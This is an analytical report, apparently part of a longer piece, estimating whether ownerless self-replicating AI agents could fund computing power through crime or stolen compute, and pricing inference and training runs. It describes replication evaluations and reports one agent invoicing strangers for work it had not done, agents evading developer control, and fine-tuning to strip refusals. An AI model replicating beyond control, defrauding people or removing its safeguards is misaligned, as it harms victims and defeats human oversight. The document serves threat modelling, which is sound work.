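# Could ownerless AI agents afford frontier-class AI? Criminal income, stolen computing power and the cost of models

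## What ownerless AI agents would have to pay for

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as answer. The software passes the model's output to a web browser, a command line or a payment service, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. Companies and individuals run such agents and pay for them. An ownerless AI agent acts by itself over long periods, and no person or organisation controls it. An agent could become ownerless if its operator loses interest or disappears, if somebody deliberately releases it as an experiment, or if it copies itself to machines that its developer cannot reach.

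An AI agent without an owner must still pay for computer time or take it without paying. A model is a large file of numbers, and a chip must carry out many billions of operations to produce each word. These chips are expensive, use a lot of power and belong to somebody. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's running costs into five parts: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. By its definition, an agent breaks even when its expected revenue over a day or a week at least equals the sum of the five. An agent that falls short need not stop at once. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) points out that an agent would know how long its resources would last and could stretch them by accepting less accurate output.

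An agent that earns more than it spends can rent more chips and run copies of itself on them, which can then earn money and do the same. Whether the number of copies grows or they die out also depends on how fast others shut them down. Ordinary rule-based software can handle the renting and copying, at least in simulation and with cheap servers that contain no AI chips. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built such a system in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. Each rented server shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its finances and may extend its own lease, pay for a new server and give it a starting sum, or, if its lease is about to lapse, send its remaining money to the richest server in the fleet. They tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Starting with a single sum of €10,000,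 the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With a simulated income added, it stayed at 40 to 80 servers for all 510 days of the test. The test didn't show how to earn that income, which is the hard part for ownerless AI agents.

### Where the question comes from

METR, then the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, first raised the question in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, abilities they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They also raised the possibility that copies would train their own models further or train successors. Their four test agents solved only the easiest of twelve tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, soon had its own version of the test,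 which also covered money. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes the company as looking for "meaningful progress towards accumulating resources".

Hjalmar Wijk, a member of the same team, set out the financial condition in a personal post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*. An agent crosses his threshold only if it makes more money, for instance through contract work or cybercrime, than it spends on its upkeep and computing power. He took the sums seriously because a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry could come to billions of dollars. Wijk acknowledged that no laboratory can test whether a system would accumulate billions, so he assumed that an agent able to go from one copy to a few could go on to many. Checking that assumption requires market figures and prices.

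The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took the abilities apart in 2025. UK AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations grouped under four abilities that an agent would need in order to replicate outside a laboratory:

- obtaining the model's parameters
- installing itself on new machines
- obtaining resources, which means the money or computing power to run new copies
- keeping its hold on those machines over time

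The best of the seven models AISI tested had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. In the "obtaining resources" evaluations, the models navigated computing providers' websites, handled cryptocurrency payments and persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. These results are old for this field, and AISI expected the identity-check result to improve quickly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute's later Frontier AI Trends Report found fast increases in self-replication abilities. AISI did not claim that a model that passed every part could do the whole task, and passing every part would not show that an agent's income exceeded its costs.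 Qu and colleagues say the field lacks good tests that measure revenue and cost together.

By late 2026 AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that fully supported itself financially, and the trials and claims described below do not establish that one exists.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the most direct trial, which was small. A company gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. They earned nothing, and the company lost about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases. An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, put one model in charge of a live phone app for 24 hours. It brought in no new revenue and lost $447. The seven-model trial shows that a capable model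 with starting money does not automatically cover its own costs. It is weak evidence of what a better-designed agent could earn in a year, because it lasted only three days and several of the agents chose to stay idle for most of that time.

Claims on the other side come mostly from the people who built the agents. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that a developer told an agent its owner had died, and says it then won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours. Nobody has verified this, and the account doesn't give the agent's running costs. Automaton, an agent launched in February 2026, pays its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet and is supposed to fund copies of itself from its profits, but Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* gives no earnings for it. Qu and colleagues treat Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a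 cryptocurrency wallet, as a partial case, and remark that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

### The units of computing power

Estimating what agents could afford requires converting money into computing power, and the terms for computing power are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The computation that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. One such computation is a training run. | A developer feeds trillions of words through a model and adjusts the parameters as it goes. |
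| Inference | Running a finished model to produce output. | A model writes one email. |
| Open weights | Parameters that anyone can download and run. | Meta published the parameters of its Llama models. |
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation, the unit for the size of a training run. | Multiplying two numbers is one FLOP. |
| Utilisation | The share of a chip's peak speed that a computation achieves. | A chip that could do 1,000 operations in a given instant and does 400 has a utilisation of 40%. |
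| GPU-hour | One AI chip in use for one hour, the unit in which providers rent out computing power. | Eight chips for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. |
| H100-equivalent | An amount of computing power stated as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. | Nvidia's older A100 has roughly a third of the H100's peak speed, so 300 of them count as about 100. |

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format that developers have commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600). A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 700,000 GPU-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips.

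Two mistakes are common in this calculation. People confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP per second, a speed. They also take the chip's peak speed from the wrong line of the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists higher speeds for less precise number formats and for a "sparse" mode that most training runs do not use. Using either of these higher figures can double the apparent speed and halve the apparent cost.

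### Four things that money could buy

"Affording frontier-class AI" can mean several things, which differ enormously in cost. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A near-frontier model is about as capable as the best models were less than a year earlier. An ownerless agent could try to buy the following, listed from least to most expensive.

1. Running copies of an open-weight model. The parameters cost nothing, so the agent pays only for inference, and the convenient unit is the agent-hour, one copy working for one hour. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. An agent could instead pay a company for access to a closed model, and some resellers take cryptocurrency, but the company could then cut it off.

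2. Adapting an open-weight model by further training. Here the agent starts from the published parameters and adjusts them with extra data, to make the model better at a particular trade, say, or to remove its refusals. This takes far less computation than the original training run. Wijk put a small exercise of this kind on his list of tasks that many self-replicating agents should be able to do.

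3. Training a near-frontier model from scratch. The agent would need a very large number of chips, closely connected, for weeks or months, together with the data and the skill to use them. It would also have to absorb the cost of runs that fail.

4. Keeping pace with the leading laboratories. A single training run is not enough for this, because the frontier moves. The price is a laboratory's whole R&D compute, meaning all the computing power that it spends on developing models, experiments and failed runs included, and the bill comes again every year.

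Rohlf, who is sceptical of the whole scenario, thinks legitimate online work would probably pay for running a model and adapting it through further training, but not for training new models from scratch. He thinks a steady income from crime could in theory pay for that. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a piece of fiction about escaped AI systems, describes a similar limit. Its escaped systems adjust their own models but lack the computing power for meaningful advances. Both views are judgements, and neither is based on comparing income after costs with the price of a training run.

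The four expenses differ in timing as well as size. Running copies and keeping pace with the laboratories are continuing expenses, while adapting or training a model is a one-time expense. Income must therefore be stated over a period before it can be compared with them. Agents that clear $1 million a month can make a $12 million purchase if they save for a year and spend nothing on growth in the meantime.

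### The estimate in one line

Spendable income plus the value of stolen computing power, compared with the price of each of the four purchases.

Income and stolen computing power must be measured over the same period. Stolen computing power counts as income, valued at the rent an agent saves by running on somebody else's machine. If the agent instead uses the machine to mine cryptocurrency, only the proceeds count, because adding the saved rent would count the same machine twice.

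Analysts often overlook how much of an agent's income it can spend. Gross takings are what victims or customers pay, and net profit is what remains to spend after partners, launderers, running costs and losses. In the 72-hour trial at Bottleneck Labs, one of the seven agents, which ran on the model Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices at once and nobody paid, so the seven agents' gross takings were $0. Their combined net result was a loss of nearly $3,200.

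Ownerless agents could pay for computing power only out of net profit, because the rest of their income would already have gone on expenses. Rohlf instead compares the cost of training new models with the average ransom payment in 2024, which he puts at about $5 million. Suppose, using invented figures, that the group supplying the ransomware keeps a fifth of such a payment ($1 million), laundering takes a quarter of the rest (another $1 million), and running costs and failed attacks take $1 million more. That leaves a profit of $2 million, which would not cover a $3 million training run even though the original payment would.

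The mistake is larger when the figure is a total for a whole industry. The billions Wijk had in mind are what victims and clients pay to everyone already in the industry. To estimate the agents' income, an analyst has to decide what share of that money they would capture, and then make the same deductions from that share.

An analyst who uses net profit to judge whether the agents could afford the cheapest of the four purchases can count computing costs twice. Net profit is what remains after paying for the computing used by the copies that earned it, so it is available for additional copies. Subtracting the original copies' costs again makes the agents look poorer than they are.

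## Pricing many running copies of an open-weight model

Running copies of an open-weight model is the cheapest of the four purchases. The cost of an agent-hour is the hourly rent of a chip divided by the number of agents the chip can serve at once. Rents are market prices that an analyst can look up, but the number of agents per chip is much less certain. It depends on the model, how much text each agent has to keep in its context, and how busy the operator keeps its machines. Together, these factors can change the cost of an agent-hour more than a hundredfold.

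### Choosing the model

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese developers and include Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Whether an agent running one of them counts as near-frontier depends on how far that model trails the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmark results into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 it had found an average lag of three months.

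The lag is longer in cyber tasks, which matter more to an agent that lives off cybercrime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In July, AISI had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on narrow tasks, and like Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI's earlier measurements had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. The two organisations used different tests and compared different models, so their figures don't show whether the gap widened between July and October, but on either figure the best open-weight models are near-frontier.

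An older open-weight model may not be near-frontier. Much of the arithmetic below uses Kimi K2.6, because it led the open-weight models on Epoch's index in May 2026 and its serving costs are unusually well documented. It scores 152, close to GPT-5 from August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. K2.6 is therefore more than a year behind, just outside the definition of near-frontier, so costs worked out for it are on the low side for a near-frontier model.

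### Finding the smallest machine

A model can run at a useful speed only if it fits in the memory of the chips that run it. The requirement is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory per conversation × number of conversations

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this calculation for K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, the parameters take up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven would hold them, but providers usually rent out H100s in servers of eight, which have 640 GB in total.

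The other 140 GB is for working memory. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. It stores intermediate results for every token in its context, the text it is working with, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. On Epoch's figures, K2.6 needs about 280 MB for a context of 8,000 tokens, or 35 KB per token, so a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB. The server has room for at most 31 conversations of that length, or 160 of 25,000 tokens, and somewhat fewer in practice because the software needs memory too.

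The same calculation for other models gives the results below. The parameter counts for GLM-5.3, V4 Pro and K3 come from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of how well different chips run AI agents.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Smallest Nvidia eight-chip server with room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | H100 (640 GB) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | H100 (640 GB) |
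| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | H200 (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | B300 (about 2,300 GB) |

Two errors are common here. One is to assume 4 bits per parameter for a model that the operator will run at 8. Running K2.6 at 8 bits would double the memory it needs and require two H100 servers. The other is to use the number of parameters active for each token, which developers often quote, instead of the total. K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, but different tokens need different parameters, so all trillion have to be in memory. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Using it in the memory formula gives 16 GB, which wrongly suggests that K2.6 would fit on a gaming card.

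### What a chip costs to rent

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm's price history, in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, goes one month further. The ranges below cover the middle half of the prices the firm collected, in dollars per GPU-hour.

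| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.70–3.00 | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | No figure |

The three columns differ because they cover different kinds of sale. A one-year contract is cheaper because the customer commits to a year and typically pays a quarter in advance. On-demand customers pay more because they can leave at any time. The composite index combines contract prices with posted prices from marketplaces, specialist AI clouds and large general clouds such as Amazon's, with more weight on the large clouds. In January 2026 it was above the middle of the on-demand range, which would make sense if the large clouds charge the most.

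Posted prices can also hide a shortage, because providers change them rarely and often only after contract prices have moved. The composite index barely changed between October and March, while contract prices rose by more than a third and on-demand chips sold out. Some customers were then competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a newer chip, on terms that let Amazon take it back.

The composite index is a better guide for ownerless agents than the contract price, because a one-year commitment with payment in advance suits an established company. The index's latest figures are $2.82 for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200, the latter listed for April 2026. SemiAnalysis thought in March that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, so an estimate for late 2026 should allow for higher rents.

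### From chip rent to agent-hour

The next quantity is the number of tokens an agent writes in an hour. Epoch took 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users accept, which is close to what Moonshot's own service delivers for K2.6. An agent writing nonstop at this speed produces 126,000 tokens an hour. This is similar to actual use at Meta, where Epoch calculated from reported totals that employees each used about a million output tokens a day, or 125,000 an hour over an eight-hour day.

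Then comes the number of tokens a chip can produce. Epoch modelled K2.6 running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, and adjusted the model to match real test runs. Dividing its totals by the number of chips, and using the B200's rent of $3.68 because the index has no price for the other two, gives:

| Context per request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Output per chip | Agents per chip | Cost of an agent-hour |
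|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 168 | $0.02 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 | $0.07 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 147 | 4 | $0.88 |

The longest context costs 40 times as much as the shortest because the model has to process more input before it starts to write, and the chips have to read more working memory for every token. An analyst who applies a chatbot benchmark's throughput figure to agents will greatly underestimate their cost.

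Sources disagree about how long agents' contexts are. Epoch considers 25,000 tokens typical of coding agents, and NVIDIA gives a mean of about 27,000 for the requests in a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In Quilici and colleagues' test, the median request to V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000. Those requests came from recorded coding-agent sessions of SemiAnalysis staff, who may be unusually heavy users. An agent that works alone for days would probably build up long contexts too.

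Epoch's figures overstate the cost of long contexts because Epoch treated every request as new, with the model processing the whole input each time. A working agent resends nearly the same text with a little added, so the server can reuse stored results. To include this effect, Quilici and colleagues replayed whole sessions, running 196 sessions of V4 Pro at once on an eight-chip B200 server. Over 90% of the input came from stored results. The server rents for $29.44 an hour at the index price, or $0.15 an hour per session. Some sessions may have run more slowly than 35 tokens a second, so this is a low estimate for an agent that never pauses. It is still the best starting point because it comes from a measurement of agents at work.

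### Why a small operator pays more

The $0.15 figure is for a full server. To write one token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, but they can use the same read for many conversations at once, which is called batching. In the idealised version of Epoch's model, a rack of 72 GB200s takes 0.87 milliseconds to read K2.6's 500 GB, and each extra conversation with an 8,000-token context adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds. With 100 conversations the rack produces 109,000 tokens a second. With about 870 it produces 667,000, six times as many for the same rent. Beyond that point the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, so adding conversations slows the others without raising total output.

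An operator with only one copy has to rent the whole B200 server for a single agent, at $29.44 an agent-hour, almost 200 times the cost on a full server. K2.6 on an H100 server would cost $22.56. The operator could avoid this cost by using a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a single copy could run on a gaming computer, though benchmark scores may overstate how well small models do on the long tasks that an agent has to finish.

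Older chips also raise the cost. Quilici and colleagues found that on Qwen3.5, a smaller open-weight model, the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the older H100. On V4 Pro, they found that the B200 and B300 did about the same amount of work per dollar. If the 12-fold difference also applied to V4 Pro, an agent-hour on H100s would cost about $1.80. The H100's low rent is therefore a poor guide to the cost of running agents, although the chip remains good value for training.

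Ownerless agents might also choose to run fewer copies on each server than it can hold. Packing 196 copies onto one machine saves money, but a provider that shuts down the machine stops all 196. Spreading the copies over many machines protects them from a single shutdown but gives up much of the saving.

### Comparing with API prices

Most customers pay a company by the token instead of renting chips. Their programs send requests to the model through an interface called an API. API prices provide a check on the figures above, because a seller has to cover all its costs.

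Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, so an agent that produces 126,000 output tokens an hour costs $0.50 an hour for output alone. Input makes up most of an agent's bill. Epoch estimated that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from K2.6 along with 25 input tokens for each output token, most of them at the lower price for cached input. On that estimate, the full price is $12 per million output tokens, or $1.51 an agent-hour.

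That is 20 times the $0.07 in the table for contexts of 25,000 tokens. Profit probably explains little of the gap, because Epoch guesses that K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to serve. More likely, real services perform well below the ideal because chips sit idle when demand is low, some hardware is older and the software is imperfect. A Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that when Epoch checked a later model of chip performance against K3, GB300s delivered about half the predicted output. Ownerless agents would have no obvious way to run their servers better than Moonshot does, so $1.51 is a reasonable high estimate.

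Closed models cost more. By the same calculation, $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which comes to $7.56 an agent-hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that if a fifth of that capacity served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue by the agent-hours that fifth would supply gives a rougher estimate for the newest models of $9 to $92 an agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired.

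The same chips could run about 1.9 billion V4 Pro agents, 11 to 58 times as many. The choice of model can therefore affect the cost far more than changes in rents.

### From one copy to a million

A copy that runs nonstop works 8,760 hours a year. The table shows what those hours cost on B200 servers rented at the index price and running 196 copies of V4 Pro each, and what they cost at K2.6's API price. The API is cheaper for a single copy but more expensive for the larger numbers of copies.

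| Copies | Low case, per year | High case, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,000 (API price) | $258,000 (one server) |
| 100 | $258,000 (one server) | $1.3 million (API price) |
| 10,000 | $13 million (52 servers) | $132 million (API price) |
| 1 million | $1.3 billion (5,103 servers) | $13 billion (API price) |

Running 100 copies on a rented server costs the same as running one, because the smallest rental is a whole machine. At these prices, renting a server becomes cheaper than the API at about 20 copies. Above a few hundred copies, the cost rises in proportion to the number of copies.

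K3 would cost more than the table shows. It has 1.75 times as many parameters as V4 Pro, and Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models. One of those is Claude Fable 5. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the chips that could run 1.9 billion V4 Pro agents could run only 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents. If K3 needed as much computing power per agent as Fable 5, which is only a guess, the low case would rise from $0.15 to between about $5 and $9.50 an agent-hour, and a million copies would cost at least $40 billion a year.

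The low case for a million copies requires about 41,000 B200s, and the table assumes that the agents can rent them without raising the price. That is doubtful in a market where SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s.

An analyst who compares an agent's annual costs with a freelancer's annual earnings should also convert both to hourly figures, because an agent running without pause works more than four times as many hours as a full-time worker. For this reason, Li and Bye equate 1.9 billion such agents to about 8 billion full-time workers.

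### How fast the price falls

David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate, according to Stewart, that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. An earlier Epoch summary gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Lower rental prices explain only a small part of this. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, less than a 2.5-fold drop in over two years. The rest must come mainly from smaller models that match older large ones, better software and newer chips. According to the Russian article, a GB300 does eight times as much agent work as an H200 by Epoch's measure. Epoch expects the next generation to bring only a further 2.2-fold gain.

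If prices fall 13-fold a year, running a million agents as capable as today's V4 Pro would cost about $100 million in a year's time, down from $1.3 billion. Agents that have to stay near the frontier won't get cheaper that quickly, because near-frontier models keep getting larger. K2.6 was the leading open-weight model in May 2026, and by August Moonshot had K3, with 2.8 times as many parameters. An analyst should therefore decide at the start whether the agents need only a fixed level of ability, perhaps enough for a particular kind of fraud, or have to keep pace with the best models that defenders have.

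However, a shortage of chips puts upward pressure on prices. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It therefore expected the price of tokens from large models to rise. More recent data in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* show that the supply of tokens for agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold growth is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

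If agents keep the same model on the same chips, their costs rise in proportion to rent. The 38% rise between October and March would increase the cost of an agent-hour from $0.15 to $0.21. For agents that can switch to newer models and chips, the same rise would only slow the decline in costs. At a decline of 47% a quarter, costs would fall by about 65% over five months with steady rents, or about 52% with the 38% rise. Rents would have to rise by almost 90% every quarter to cancel the decline. At the $14 that some customers were trying to pay for a B200, an agent-hour on a full server costs $0.57, nearly four times the low case and enough to offset about half a year of falling prices.

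## Pricing a training run

Ownerless agents that trained their own model, instead of running copies of a published one, would face a large one-time expense. Its size depends on how much computation the run takes, how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put these together in one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

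The division gives the run's GPU-hours, and the rent turns those into dollars.

The usual estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 GPU has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation it performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, the training run would take 18.7 million GPU-hours. It would cost $44 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour, the March 2026 price on a one-year contract.

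Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. By the same calculation, the run would take 468 million GPU-hours and cost $1.1 billion. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 8,700 H100s for a run of GPT-4's size and 217,000 for one of Grok 4's. Both runs are priced as if repeated on H100s at 2026 rents, so the figures differ from what OpenAI and xAI paid.

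### Varying utilisation and price

Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for most of a training run and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00. They chose low utilisation figures because the Chinese companies they studied used the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. The table goes up to 40% utilisation, which is plausible on H100s.

| Utilisation | Run | $1.50 an hour | $2.35 an hour | $3.00 an hour |
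|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | GPT-4 size | $56 million | $88 million | $112 million |
| 15% | Grok 4 size | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 30% | GPT-4 size | $28 million | $44 million | $56 million |
| 30% | Grok 4 size | $0.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 40% | GPT-4 size | $21 million | $33 million | $42 million |
| 40% | Grok 4 size | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

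The highest cost is more than five times the lowest for the same amount of computation. Ownerless agents would probably pay more than the contract price. At the composite index price of $2.82, the two runs cost $53 million and $1.3 billion at 30% utilisation. All of these figures assume closely connected chips in one place. Training across scattered machines lowers utilisation further.

A single utilisation figure is too simple for recent models. After learning from text, they go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its parameters according to the results. Utilisation is lower in this stage because the model has to write out every attempt, which makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu's main text puts it at 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. If a tenth of a run's FLOP goes on reinforcement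 learning at 5% utilisation and the rest runs at 30%, the run costs 50% more than the formula gives for 30% throughout.

Estimating the chip time directly avoids the problem. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, using what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how far the company scaled up. It estimated 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, less than half the $1.1 billion above. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed a utilisation of 57%, which is high enough to suggest that xAI used a faster, less precise number format for part of the work, or that one of Epoch's two estimates is wrong. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Until better evidence appears, $490 million to $1.1 billion is a fair range for Grok 4. When a developer has published a model's GPU-hours, it is better to multiply them by the hourly rent than to estimate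 the cost from FLOP and utilisation.

### Renting, owning and paying staff

The formula prices a run as if the developer rented every chip. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with two others.

Their preferred method, which suits a developer that owns its chips, adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear. For a chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, their formula gives about $1.47 per hour of training in the chip's first year, before electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average.

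That gap has since closed, at least for Grok 4, where Epoch's estimates by rental and by depreciation are both $490 million, probably because H100 rents have fallen since late 2023.

Depreciation understates what a buyer with no chips would have to pay upfront. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of depreciation and electricity for the training run. An established company can reuse the chips to train its next model or serve customers. Ownerless agents would have to raise the $800 million first and then keep the hardware safe from seizure, so rental prices are a more realistic basis for estimating their costs.

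The third method adds the cost of experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined, staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total. Later accounts suggest a lower proportion. Epoch AI lists $72 million for staff and $183 million for R&D compute at the Chinese developer Z.ai in the first half of 2025, and $48 million and $142 million at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, in the first nine months of that year. At each company, staff made up about a quarter of the two combined.

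Ownerless agents would pay no salaries, but the copies doing the research would need computing power. Running a thousand copies nonstop for a year would cost $1.3 million at $0.15 per agent-hour, the rate for a full server, or $13 million at K2.6's API price. Both figures are small compared with the cost of a large training run. An estimate that leaves out salaries assumes that copies of an open-weight model could do the work of an experienced research team, which is a separate question.

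Cottier and colleagues also found that the depreciation cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their data ended in 2023. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the record cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about 2-fold a year. At the old rate, it would have risen 18-fold. However, the record covers only models with a cost estimate. Grok 4 cost 12 times as much as GPT-4 and came out a little over two years later, a rate of nearly 3-fold a year. In September 2026 it was still the largest known run. The apparent slowdown since Grok 4 may be due only to the leading developers disclosing less.

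### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of the final run, the computation that produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data, repeats failed runs and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went on final runs. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

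| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development months before the release. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and applied the formula. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation,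 rent and the missing FLOP counts to get a central figure and a range for each share.

The OpenAI total is less certain. According to Epoch AI, press reports based on investor documents from September 2024 put the year's spending at $3 billion for training plus $1 billion for research, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. Most of the $480 million for final runs was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch's ranges for that run are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Middle values from these ranges give a cost of about $400 million.

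MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total omits any research done on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

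Even with these uncertainties, the three companies spent roughly $4 to $10 on R&D compute for every dollar they spent on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had allowed for total computation of only 1.2 to 4 times the final run, which now looks too low. The newer multiplier covers a year's work on all of a company's models, so applying it to a single run assumes that one model needs the same proportion of research, though a developer with one modest goal might need less.

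### The low-cost Chinese runs

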